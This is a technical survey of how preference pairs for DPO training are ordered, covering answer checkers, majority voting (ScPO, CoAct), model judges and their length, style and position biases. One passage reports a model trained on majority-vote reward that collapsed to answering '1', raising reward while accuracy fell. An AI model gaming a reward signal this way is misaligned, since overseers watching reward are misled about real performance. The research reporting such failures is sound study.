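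Losing these prompts may do little harm. Xiong and colleagues draw three samples per problem to estimate its difficulty. They average eight samples per problem overall, and the rest go to problems of middling difficulty, defined as those the model solves 12.5% to 87.5% of the time. If half the problems fall in that range, each of them gets ten more samples. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way averaged 47.5% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.7% when every problem got eight samples. The average was 42.2% when the extra samples went to the hardest problems instead.

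### Errors in the checker and the key

A program usually compares each answer with the key, and it can reject a correct one. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases in which only the notation differs, such as $(3, \infty)$ where the key has $(3, +\infty)$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. When rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports that the problem is worst for answers in the form of lists or text. In that paper, a rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of 50,000 answers that a Gemini model had judged correct, while a language model trained as a checker accepted 78.7%.

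A correct solution that the checker misses lands in the incorrect group. If the checker accepts a share $r$ of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, the share of the incorrect group that is really correct is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

When $r$ is 90%, the share of rejected responses that are correct is 9% for a problem the model solves half the time, 29% for one it solves 80% of the time, and 66% for one it solves 95% of the time. Easy prompts therefore have the highest share of wrongly rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

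These mistakes produce gold ties rather than reversed pairs. Ranking by process reward could make such ties more common, because a sound solution in unusual notation would probably score well and rank at the top of the group marked incorrect.

A checker's accuracy depends heavily on how developers set it up. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared four checkers by hand on a small sample before training, and found that two of them more often accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

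Using a language model as the checker brings a different risk, since it may accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, one such checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and missed 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and missed 10.4% of correct ones. For a problem that the model solves half the time, and with independent errors, those rates imply the following pairs:

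| Checker | Correct order | Wrong order | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Language model | 57% | 6% | 14% | 23% |

The language model's ordering accuracy is still 91%, because a pair is reversed only when two errors occur together. But in more than a third of its pairs, the two answers tie under the gold labels, mostly because both are wrong.

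Tests for code also tend to accept incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi report that an 80-fold expansion of the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, lowered measured success rates by up to 28.9%. Programs that pass only the original tests would have entered preference pairs as chosen responses.

An error in the answer key can reverse a pair, so that a wrong response that matches the key is preferred and a correct one is rejected. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard question set, and found that 16 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. School mathematics should have far fewer such errors, but a developer who moves to harder problems can't assume that the key is right.

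### Right answers from faulty reasoning

An answer key tests only the final answer. In an example from *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, some students work out $(-8) - (-5)$ by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the result is negative, which gives the correct answer of −3. The same rule fails on $(-5) - (-8)$. That solution would go into the correct group if a model wrote it, and DPO would make the model more likely to use the faulty rule.

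How often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning depends on what counts as a fault. Yeadon and colleagues had three frontier models solve 79 of the physics questions and labelled the first false step in each solution. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step. They counted any false claim, whether or not the answer depended on it, so the share of arguments that fail is probably much smaller. *EngTrace* (2025) reports arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of correct answers to engineering problems, depending on the model. In the olympiad solutions that people annotated for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), most of the flawed reasoning was logical fallacies and guesses.

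Guessing matters most on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows nothing about a question with four options, seven or eight of its 30 samples will be correct by luck, and every chosen response for that question will come from them. Pang and colleagues recognized this problem on ARC, but accuracy there still rose from 77.8% to 86.7%. Ranking by process reward often doesn't remove the lucky guesses, because the correct group is usually the smaller one on a hard question, so all of its members enter the pairs.

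### Responses made worse on purpose

Without an answer key, a developer can produce a response that ought to be worse. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, did this to train a judge model:

1. A language model answers an instruction in the normal way. This is the chosen response.
2. The model writes a modified instruction that is closely related to the original but different in meaning.
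3. It writes a good answer to the modified instruction, which becomes the rejected response to the original.

If the original instruction is to list three causes of the French Revolution, the modified one might be to list three consequences. The rejected response is then fluent and accurate but answers the wrong question. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad response. The resulting judge scored 80.7% on RewardBench, compared with 83.8% when they used modified instructions.

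The presumed order can fail if the modified instruction is so similar that its answer suits the original equally well, or if the model answers a hard original badly and does better on an easier variant. Wang and colleagues filtered the pairs by having the judge compare each one up to 15 times and dropping it if no verdict matched the presumed order. This removes very little, because a judge that chose at random would match at least once in 15 tries 99.997% of the time. Even a judge that favoured the supposedly worse response nine times out of ten would let the pair through 79% of the time.

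The evidence that the order usually holds is indirect. Over five rounds of this training, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge improved from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. That improvement would be unlikely if a large share of the pairs were reversed, but it doesn't measure how many were.

Editing a response gives more control. In the earlier example of 48 + 27, the wrong solution is a copy of the right one without the carried 1, and a program can confirm that the edit made the answer wrong. Edits to prose are less certain to make it worse, since deleting a paragraph may improve a long-winded response.

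Even a perfectly reliable order ranks responses only on the property that the developer manipulated. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) paired responses that had three bold section headings with responses that had two, and marked the ones with three as chosen. Every pair was in the intended order, but the 3-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs went from about 6 headings per response to 81, and made nearly every word a heading.

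### A stronger model's response over a weaker model's

The simplest rule always prefers the stronger model's response, regardless of the content of either response. It gives a pair for every prompt. Olmo 3's developers applied it to two models of very different sizes. Geng and colleagues used models much closer in size, preferring Qwen 2.5 3B's responses to Qwen 2.5 1.5B's on about 265,000 prompts.

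The stronger model is better on average, but not on every prompt. On GSM8K, the 3B model solves 77.7% of problems and the 1.5B model 66.2%. If their errors were independent, then

$$\text{correct order} = 0.777 \times 0.338 \approx 26\%, \qquad \text{wrong order} = 0.223 \times 0.662 \approx 15\%$$

and the ordering accuracy would be only 64%. Replacing the 1.5B model with the 0.5B version, which solves 39.2%, would raise it to 84%. Real accuracy is probably higher in both cases, because models tend to succeed on the same easy problems. If the 3B model solved everything that the 1.5B model solved, no decisive pair would be in the wrong order.

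Geng and colleagues checked the rule by having GPT-4o relabel their pairs, and its labels matched the order by model size on 80.5% of them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained about equally well on either set of labels. The prompts covered much more than mathematics, and some of the differences between responses were easy to spot. For example, the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

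GPT-4o's verdicts can be wrong, so the rule's agreement with them can differ from its accuracy. If GPT-4o were right on 90% of pairs and its errors were independent of the rule's, 80.5% agreement would mean that the rule orders about 88% of pairs correctly. Shared errors would make the true figure lower.

An overall figure also hides differences between kinds of prompt. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the 3B model scores 15.7% and the 1.5B model 15.4%, so the rule would do little better than chance on similar questions. On three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the larger model averages 57.6% and the smaller one 71.1%, so the rule would tend to prefer the less safe response. Geng and colleagues suggest this is why training on these pairs made their model easier to jailbreak. A developer can reduce the risk by first comparing the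 two models on each kind of prompt and leaving out the kinds on which the larger one is no better.

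## Pairs ordered by agreement among a model's own samples

Developers can also order pairs for problems that have no written answer. They sample several solutions from the model, treat the most common final answer as if it were correct, and prefer a solution that reaches it over one that doesn't. Choosing the most common answer is called self-consistency, and it was first used to get better answers from a finished model.

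### Why agreement can indicate correctness

Voting works when correct solutions reach the same answer and mistakes are spread over many different ones. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on 12 wrong answers, each with a probability of 5%. Two samples agree on the right answer with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and on some wrong answer with probability $12 \times 0.05^2 = 0.03$. When two samples agree, they are right 84% of the time, compared with 40% for a single sample. When three agree, they are right 98% of the time.

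Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 45%, with the remaining 15% spread over three other wrong answers. Two samples that agree are then right only 43% of the time, and three that agree are right 41% of the time.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two situations. A vote can fail through bad luck, when the model's most likely answer is right but the sample happens to favour another. It can also fail because the model's most likely answer is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance that the vote is right is:

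| Samples | Each sample right 60% of the time | Each sample right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, so when there are many possible answers it can win with less than half the votes. Drawing more samples reduces the chance that a wrong answer wins by luck, but if the model favors a wrong answer, more samples make that answer win more reliably. Wang and colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the votes alone which case applies.

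Incorrect samples agree with each other more often when few answers are possible. If a model guessed at random on four-option questions, some option would get at least four of eight votes 45% of the time, and that option would be right in only a quarter of those cases.

### Self-Consistency Preference Optimization

Prasad and colleagues turned the vote into a training method, ScPO. On mathematics problems, it works as follows:

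1. Sample eight solutions to each problem from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each solution and count the votes for each answer.
3. Pick a random solution with the most common answer as the chosen response, and one with the least common answer as the rejected response.
4. Drop the problem if the most common answer has less than half the votes.
5. Train on the pairs, giving more weight to those with a wider gap in votes.
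6. Have a model write new problems that resemble the old ones, order pairs for them in the same way, and repeat with the trained model.

The loss for one pair is the DPO loss with the added likelihood term, multiplied by a weight $\omega$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\omega\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big) + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right], \qquad \omega = \frac{v_w - v_l}{k}$$

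Here $v_w$ and $v_l$ are the votes for the chosen and rejected answers, $k$ is the number of samples, and $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response. The experiments used $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$. The reference model is the one that wrote the responses, so it changes each round.

Suppose that eight samples give answer A five votes, B two and C one. A solution with answer A becomes the chosen response and the one with answer C the rejected response. The weight is $(5 - 1)/8 = 0.5$, so the pair counts half as much as a pair with a weight of 1. Whether the order is right depends on which answer is correct:

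| Correct answer | Outcome for the pair |
|---|---|
| A (5 votes) | Correct order |
| B (2 votes) | Both responses wrong |
| C (1 vote) | Wrong order |
| None of these | Both responses wrong |

A wrong majority answer therefore reverses the pair only if the rejected response is correct. This is most likely on hard problems, because correct solutions to them are rare and the rule rejects the rarest answer.

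In the second round, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 70% of the votes on GSM8K and 60% on MATH. The example pair would pass on MATH, which then required five votes, but not on GSM8K, which required six. A training round makes the model more consistent, so its eight samples more often share one answer, leaving no different answer to reject. Prasad and colleagues therefore also drew the second set of eight samples, with more randomness.

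Harder problems were much less likely to yield a pair. In the first round, about 5,300 of 6,700 GSM8K problems (79%) yielded one, but only about 600 of 6,700 MATH problems (9%) did, compared with 2,700 when the answer key was used. The newly written problems made up part of the difference, adding 1,200 pairs in the first round and 2,500 in the second. These problems need no answers, and the threshold helps remove those that make no sense, since their solutions seldom agree.

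ScPO doesn't need known answers to order its pairs. In the experiments, however, Prasad and colleagues held back about 800 problems with known answers for each mathematics dataset, and used them to set the threshold and choose which saved version of the model to keep.

### Training results

They started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, which has had no instruction training. After two rounds, its accuracy with one answer per problem was as follows:

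| Source of the order | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Reward model | 50.1% | 18.1% |
| Votes (ScPO) | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Answer key | 64.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer key, plus votes on new problems | 66.6% | 20.5% |

According to the paper's table, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 19.9 points to 61.0% after one round, and the total gain reached 22.74 points after two. The paper's text attributes the 22.74-point gain to a single round.

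Order was not the only difference between the voted pairs and the reward-model pairs, because the voted pairs also carried weights and some came from new problems. The first round on GSM8K is a cleaner comparison because the 5,300 voted pairs and 5,500 reward-model pairs came from the same set of problems. Even without weights, training on the voted pairs gave 58.5% accuracy, against 48.7% for the reward-model pairs, more of which were in the wrong order. On MATH, the reward-model pairs gave slightly higher accuracy after one round (18.1% against 17.4%), perhaps because there were 6,400 of them and only 1,800 voted pairs.

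The trained model scored 63.9% on GSM8K with a single answer, while the starting model scored only 51.8% when it voted over eight samples. The model therefore learned more than to give its original majority answer every time. Training on some problems must have helped with others, though part of the gain may come from learning to finish a solution in the required format. A third round added less than half a point on either dataset.

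The results also held on Llama 3.1 8B. Two rounds of voting reached 64.2% on GSM8K and 23.2% on MATH, compared with 65.5% and 22.9% for pairs from the answer key.

ScPO also improved accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid of houses and their occupants from a list of clues. Two rounds of ScPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct from 11.6% to 18.1%, while one round of training on pairs ordered by a reward model left it at 11.3%. Llama 3 70B scored 17.2%, but the difference from 18.1% is too small on 1,000 puzzles to show which model is better. The 8B model had also trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions. Most of its improvement came from easy puzzles, where accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles, accuracy rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

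Giving every pair the same weight lowered accuracy:

| | Weighted by votes | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, round 1 | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| GSM8K, round 2 | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| MATH, round 1 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| MATH, round 2 | 19.7% | 18.7% |

Weighting did better in every case except one, although the paper's caption describes weighting as better in all cases. When the models voted over eight samples at test time, the unweighted model scored 25.6% on MATH after the second round, and the weighted model scored 24.6%.

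### How closely votes track correctness

To test the link between votes and correctness, Prasad and colleagues compared the most and least common answers to each test problem. Somers' D was 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. It was highest on ZebraLogic's puzzles even though the model solved few of them. The likely reason is that a puzzle's answer is a whole grid. A grid with five houses and five attributes can be filled in $(5!)^5$, or about 25 billion, ways, so two wrong solutions seldom match exactly. This may also be why the first round could accept a puzzle's answer with only two votes out of 16.

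The number of samples matters a great deal:

| Samples per problem | Somers' D, GSM8K | Somers' D, ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

With two samples, the vote is either unanimous or tied. Prasad and colleagues attribute the low values to how few answers receive more than one vote. Much of the rise may therefore come from fewer ties rather than fewer wrongly ordered pairs.

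Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, report an even closer link. They trained Llama 3 8B for four rounds on pairs ordered mostly by votes, and after each round they calculated the correlation between vote share and accuracy on test problems. It rose from 0.87 to 0.97 on GSM8K, from 0.91 to 0.98 on MATH, and from 0.78 to 0.95 on physics problems from the WebInstruct dataset.

These values are hard to interpret. The paper describes comparing the vote share of each problem's top answer with whether that answer was correct, and mentions no grouping of problems. But a correlation of 0.97 across single problems would be extraordinarily high. Suppose that vote shares of 1/8 through 8/8 are equally common, and that answers with each share are right exactly that often. Even with such perfectly calibrated votes, the correlation across single problems would be only 0.58. Averaging accuracy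 over all problems with the same vote share would raise it to 1.00.

A figure of 0.97 on single problems would require almost all right answers to have one vote share and almost all wrong answers another. That would leave few confident mistakes, but Xu and colleagues found many. They may have averaged over groups, or measured accuracy as the share of a problem's samples that were correct, which equals the vote share whenever the majority is right.

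Their figures for agreement with GPT-5 are more useful. GPT-5, given the correct answers for reference, agreed with 78% to 83% of the marked orders for Llama's GSM8K and MATH pairs. For the stronger Qwen3 4B, it agreed with 86% to 93%.

### Searching for confident mistakes

A developer who uses a few trusted labels only on the problems where votes are most divided will miss cases in which the model is consistently wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) strictly defines such a mistake as one where the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 random samples all give an equivalent answer. No threshold on the vote can remove these mistakes, because the samples all agree.

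Xu and colleagues designed CoAct to look for both kinds of error. In each round, the model samples eight answers to each of 1,675 problems from GSM8K or MATH (500 for physics) and forms pairs from the most and least common answers. A trusted labeller then checks 300 pairs. Half are those whose most common answer has the lowest vote share. The other half come from the pairs that pass the voting threshold of four votes out of eight in mathematics and five in physics.

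To choose among the pairs that pass, CoAct uses distance from examples that the labeller has already verified:

1. Take the model's internal representation of each problem, a list of numbers from its second-to-last layer, and scale it to length one.
2. Collect the same representations for problems whose pairs the labeller confirmed in the previous round.
3. Measure the distance from each new problem to the nearest confirmed one.
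4. Send the 150 most distant problems to the labeller.

The underlying hypothesis is that confident mistakes occur on problems unlike those that the model handles correctly. Xu and colleagues tested it in the fourth round with Llama 3 8B:

| How the confident pairs were chosen | GSM8K | MATH | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance | 82.6% wrong | 87.3% wrong | 84.2% wrong |
| Lowest vote share | 70.4% wrong | 74.2% wrong | 72.6% wrong |

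Both rows cover only pairs that passed the threshold, and random selection found far fewer errors. Selecting pairs by distance found about 12 more errors per 100 labels than selecting them by vote share.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 performed the check using the answer key, although the paper calls it a human assessment. When the labeller finds a pair in the wrong order, CoAct swaps the two responses. Swapping can't fix a pair in which both answers are wrong.

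CoAct then trains on the 300 checked pairs together with the unchecked ones that passed the threshold. It also adds new problems, which the model writes after seeing confident examples that the labeller has confirmed. Xu and colleagues compared it with four methods that trained only on 300 checked pairs per round and differed in how they selected them. After four rounds, the results were:

| Model and test | Start | Best alternative | CoAct |
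|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.6% | 13.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, physics | 7.7% | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 69.2% | 70.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, physics | 35.9% | 52.5% | 54.0% |

The paper's introduction reports a lead of 4 to 8 points over the strongest alternative, but the table shows 0.3 to 4.8. The physics test has only 156 problems, so leads of 1 to 1.5 points there mean little.

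The advantage seems to come from the additional pairs rather than from better use of the labels. Without the unchecked pairs and the new problems, CoAct brought Llama to 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% in physics, below the best alternative on all three. Adding the unchecked pairs raised GSM8K accuracy to 41.2%, and then adding the new problems raised it to 43.6%. In the first round on MATH, CoAct raised Llama's accuracy from 4.6% to 8.5%, while all four alternatives reached about 11%. Xu and colleagues suggest that Llama was still too weak to label its own responses reliably.

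### How repeated voting can entrench mistakes

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a model that trains on the majority answer among its own samples can reinforce its mistakes. When an incorrect answer wins the vote, training makes the model more likely to give it, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin, while correct solutions go unrewarded. Incorrect majorities are much more common on harder benchmarks, so the risk is greatest where answer keys are hardest to obtain.

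*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by reinforcement learning, with a reward for matching the majority answer. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward had risen from 1.354 to 1.996, while its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. Anyone monitoring only reward or agreement would have thought training was going well. To prevent this collapse, the researchers stopped the reward from acting directly on the words of the final answer, so training could reinforce only the reasoning before it.

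Using preference pairs partly limits this process, because once all samples for a problem share one answer, there is no response to reject and the problem drops out of training. By then the model may already strongly favor the wrong answer, and training on other problems can still spread it.

Wang and colleagues, whose study separates bad luck from ingrained mistakes, also tested repeated DPO on voted pairs. They trained five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on the unlabelled questions of six benchmarks, with 32 samples and eight pairs per question at each update. Most of the 30 runs improved accuracy. For instance, Llama 3.2 3B went from 40.3% to 58.4% on MATH-500. Two runs collapsed, both on the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition. The models in those runs had started at 0.8% and 0.3% correct.

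Some of the successful runs also left the models with little variety in their answers. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, and nearly all of the final accuracies on it were whole multiples of 1/30, such as 13.3%, 16.7% and 20.0%, even though each was an average over 32 samples per question. This suggests that the models had come to give the same answer to each question almost every time, whether right or wrong.

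The method makes smaller updates when the majority is weak. Without this adjustment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42.0% instead of 45.8% on AMC, an easier competition, and 72.3% instead of 73.3% on MATH-500. But the adjustment doesn't help when a large majority of samples agree on a wrong answer, because the method treats that vote as reliable.

Incorrect votes sometimes do less damage. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, studied GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt. Using the same responses, they calculated the updates that majority votes and correct answers would each produce. Across five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two expected updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error.

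This happens because each update combines many prompts. At practical batch sizes, a prompt contributes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts, and the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Mistakes largely cancel across prompts unless they follow a common rule, in which case they add up. Wilson and colleagues showed this by corrupting correct labels in two ways. Randomly changing 20% of the labels did not change the direction of the expected update. Changing the same share according to response length reduced the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates to 0.29, where 1 means identical directions.

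A preference for answering "1" is a mistake of the second kind, since it pushes the model the same way on every prompt. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when a model trains on the same prompts so many times that the errors on them accumulate. That fits the collapses on AIME, where a model trained repeatedly on 30 questions and got most of them wrong.

Even where the updates agree, training on votes is not equivalent to training on an answer key over a whole run. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was correct on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with training on votes and 84.5% with training on correct answers. These experiments used GRPO, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO, which also gives extra weight to pairs that the model orders opposite to their labels.

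A limited number of correct labels can prevent a collapse if they replace the most harmful wrong ones. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-made labels as the main cause of collapse in its experiments, and compares ways of choosing which to correct. Runs that aimed to correct the labels that distorted the training signal most avoided collapse, while runs that used other strategies still collapsed. Training on only the corrected examples also produced strong gains.

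### Text without a final answer

Two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word, so there is no final answer to count. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replace exact matches with similarity of meaning:

1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt.
2. Use a small embedding model to turn each response into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions.
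3. Group the vectors and keep only the largest group, to remove responses that are off topic.
4. Score each remaining response by its average similarity to the others.
5. Prefer the response with the highest score to the one with the lowest, and train with DPO.

Suppose three translations remain, with a similarity of 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C. Their average similarities are 0.85 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.70 for C, so A is the chosen response and C the rejected one.

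Jiang and colleagues tested this on translation into English and on summarization, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The gains varied widely. On German, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's BLEU score, which measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, rose from 16.4 to 20.2, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rose only from 20.2 to 20.8. Training on pairs ordered by the models' own ratings was less dependable, and it lowered the same Llama model's BLEU on French from 24.3 to 11.5. Semantic voting caused no large decline in any test, and building the pairs took at most a few percent of the time that self-rating needed.

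The paper gives no ordering accuracy for its main experiments, but Jiang and colleagues tested the order indirectly by swapping the two responses in every pair and training again. These models did worse than those trained on the original order, and in nearly all cases worse than the untrained model. This suggests that the original order was better than chance, since swapping randomly ordered pairs should make little difference.

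The score measures how typical a response is, so an unusually elegant translation would score lower than an ordinary one, and an error that most of the samples share would not lower a response's score. An embedding model may also miss a small but serious difference, such as a dropped "not", because the two sentences are otherwise alike.

### Majority votes compared with answer keys

Voting can sometimes produce more useful training data than an answer key. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts both images and text, to judge which of two responses is better. For each question with a short answer, they sampled 16 responses and, if at least five agreed, paired the most common answer with a random different one. In a separate version, they used the answer key to determine which response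 was correct.

The judge then compared the responses in each pair. Lin and colleagues kept its written reasoning only if the judge chose the intended response in both presentation orders. They fine-tuned the judge on that reasoning and repeated the process. Judges trained from voted pairs scored 8.6% higher on average on a test of visual reasoning and 9.5% higher on a test of questions about images.

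Voted pairs did better partly because they yielded more training data, as the judge's verdicts on them passed the filter more often. When Lin and colleagues cut the voted data to the same size as the answer-key data, the lead shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for poor reasons, so a correct label doesn't guarantee reasoning worth learning. The vote may also have favoured questions that the model understood fairly well. With an answer key, a question can be used if just one of 16 samples is correct, and that sample may be a lucky guess.

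## Pairs ordered by reward models, model judges and people

Many prompts have no answer key and no final answer that a model's samples could agree on. For these prompts, the labeller has to judge the quality of the text itself.

A developer can order a pair with a reward model by scoring each response separately and labeling the one with the higher score as preferred. Ties are rare because the scores have many decimal places, so the reward model orders a pair even when the difference between the scores is meaningless.

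A model judge is a language model that follows written instructions to rate responses one at a time, rate several together, or compare two and pick the better one. Some judges are general chat models. Others, known as generative reward models, have extra training for the task and usually write a short critique before the verdict. Ratings tend to be whole numbers on a short scale, so many pairs tie. Direct comparisons produce fewer ties, but the verdict can depend on which response comes first.

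Human annotators also usually compare two responses. Gao and colleagues cite evidence that choosing between two options takes less mental effort than rating each one. They also note that annotators usually can't declare a tie, so they have to pick a winner even when the responses are equally good.

One kind of labeller is often trained on another's labels. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained some of their reward models on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had ordered. A reward model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's biases, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

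### The LLM-jp-4 recipe

LLM-jp-4 is a family of open Japanese and English models from October 2026. Liu and colleagues built its preference pairs as follows:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model.
2. Have gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10. The instructions tell it to judge mainly the final answer and to ignore differences in the length of the reasoning.
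3. Take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. If several share the top score, pick one of them at random. If several share the bottom score, use up to two of them, each in its own pair.
4. Keep the prompt only if the top score is above 6 and the gap is at least 2.
5. Drop a pair if the ratio of the two token lengths is above 1.5.

Here is what the rule does with some invented scores, before the length check:

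| Scores | Result |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 8, 5 | One pair: the 9 over the 5 |
| 8, 8, 6, 6 | Two pairs: one of the 8s over each 6 |
| 10, 9, 9, 9 | No pair, because the gap is only 1 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | No pair, because the top score is not above 6 |

For prompts from a separate safety dataset, the judge rates the safety of each response from 1 to 5. The higher score in a pair must be above 3, and the gap must be at least 1, so a response rated 4 can be paired with one rated 3. The smaller gap makes sense on a shorter scale, but a one-point scoring error could create or reverse some of these pairs.

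Each model trained on its own responses, so the recipe ran once for each model. It produced 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Safety pairs made up less than 1% of each set.

The gap requirement gives less protection than it seems to, because the rule picks the two extremes out of four. Suppose that four responses are equally good and that the judge gives each one a 7, 8 or 9, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The chance that at least one 7 and one 9 appear is

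$$1 - 2 \times 0.75^4 + 0.5^4 \approx 43\%$$

In those cases the recipe produces a pair in random order. This would happen less often if the developer had the judge rate each response several times and averaged the ratings.

### Length and style

Liu and colleagues limit the length ratio between the two responses in a pair because judges may favour longer answers. The limit reduces the effect on training, but a judge can still pick a response that is 1.4 times as long as the other just because it is longer. The limit also discards pairs in which the longer response really was better. Comparing the labeller's choices with gold labels on a sample of pairs is a more direct check. If the labeller picks the longer response in 70% of pairs, but the longer response is the better one in 55% according to the gold labels, length is influencing the labeller's choices.

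RM-Bench, a public test set, measures the effect of style more broadly. It pairs a correct response with one that contains a deliberate error, and each comes in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. In easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a reward model does well only if it gives substance more weight than style.

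*Patterning in Practice* (2026), a study of how to remove biases from reward models, reproduces the results of many published ones. Four of them show the range:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

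The first model does worse than chance when the wrong response has the better style. We can roughly separate the effects of correctness and style if we assume that style adds a fixed amount to the reward gap in easy pairs and subtracts the same amount in hard ones, and that the rest of the gap is normally distributed. The model's results on easy and hard pairs then imply that correctness shifts the gap by 0.51 standard deviations and style by 0.71. This predicts 69.5% accuracy on normal pairs, close to the actual 71.9%. For the last model in the table, the same calculation gives 1.75 for correctness and 0.23 for style. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the last model has 8 billion parameters and Nemotron has 340 billion.

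### Position

A judge that compares two responses may favour the one it reads first. The usual check is to run the comparison in both orders and keep the pair only if the same response wins twice.

Suppose a judge picks the better response in both orders on 60 of 100 decisive pairs, picks the worse one in both orders on 10, and picks whichever comes first on the other 30. With one randomly chosen order per pair, it gets $60 + 15 = 75$ right on average. If the developer keeps only the 70 pairs with matching verdicts, 60 of them, or 86%, are right. This filter doesn't remove the 10 pairs that the judge gets wrong in both orders. A preference for long answers produces mistakes of this kind, because the longer response is longer in either order.

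Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, had models choose between two wrong answers and measured the benefit of dropping inconsistent verdicts. Accuracy rose from 56.2% to 62.4% for GPT-4o, and from 49.6%, no better than chance, to 53.3% for Llama 3 8B.

Many judges sample their output at random, so a verdict can change after a swap even without a position effect. Feng and colleagues separated randomness from position effects by repeating every call in both orders and under several wordings. In one comparison of four judges, the randomness of calls caused 76% of the disagreement between verdicts for a Qwen judge and 89% for GPT-OSS. For Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5, position appeared to be the largest cause.

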